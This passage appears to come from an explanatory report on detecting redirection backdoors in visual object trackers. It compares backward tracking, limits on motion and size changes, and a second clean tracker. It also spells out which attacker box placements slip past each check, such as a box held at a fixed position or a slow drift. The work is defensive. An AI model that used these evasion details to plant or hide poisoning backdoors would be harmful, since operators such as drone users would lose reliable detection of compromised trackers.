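Defenders can also check whether the sequence of boxes makes sense, without inspecting the network. The entries in this table are inferred from how the attacks work, because no known experiment has tested these checks on a redirection backdoor.

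| Where the attacker puts the box | Backward tracking | Limit on jumps and size changes | Second tracker without the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a decoy | Usually detects it | Only if the jump is large | Detects it |
| At a fixed position | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it once the target has moved |
| Along a chosen path | Probably detects it | Only if the box moves very fast | Detects it |
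| On the target, at the wrong size | If the error is large | Only if the change is sudden | If the error exceeds the tolerance |

In backward tracking, the tracker uses its latest box as a new template and runs through the recent frames in reverse. If the forward tracking was normal, it should end on the original target. If the box had moved to a decoy, the tracker follows the decoy back and ends where the decoy came into view.

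The check works for a chosen path if the backdoor stays active in reverse. Suppose the trigger shifts a 40-pixel box 4 pixels right in every frame. After ten frames, the box is 40 pixels too far right. The reverse run adds another 40, so the box ends 80 pixels from a target that stood still.

However, a box held at a fixed position passes the reverse-tracking check. It starts on the target and stays in place while the target walks away. It also stays in place during the reverse run, so it ends exactly where the target stood in the first frame. Using a clean tracker for the reverse run may not help if the camera is still, since that tracker would follow a motionless patch of pavement to the same spot. Comparing the contents of the latest box with the original template should reveal the error, because the box now contains only pavement.

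A limit on how much the box can change size per frame would catch a sudden change but miss a slow one, just as a limit on how fast the box can move would miss a gradual drift. A pedestrian who walks towards a camera from 10 metres away at 1.4 metres per second appears to grow by about 0.5% per frame at 30 frames per second, so a box that shrinks by 10% in one frame is suspicious. A box that shrinks by 1% per frame takes about a second to reach 0.73 of its original size, and a person running away from the camera at 3.7 metres per second, from the same starting distance, would produce the same change.

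Running a second tracker is more promising, and the BadTrack results give this some indirect support. The clean-label trigger severely degraded OSTrack's tracking but had little effect on DiMP, so the two would often disagree when the trigger appears, even though both were trained on poisoned data. For redirection, the second tracker should have a different design and different training data. Gu and colleagues redirected both SiamFC++ and SiamRPN++ with the same kinds of poisoned data, so two Siamese trackers might both go to the wrong place.

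The second tracker also needs its own search region. If it searches around the first tracker's box, or restarts from that box after a disagreement, it will soon be searching around the decoy too.

Clean trackers' boxes can also differ. On LaSOT's long videos, even Cheng's cleanly trained trackers often placed their boxes poorly, so comparing them would raise many false alarms. A difference also doesn't show which tracker is wrong, so a drone could respond by hovering until its operator marks the target again.
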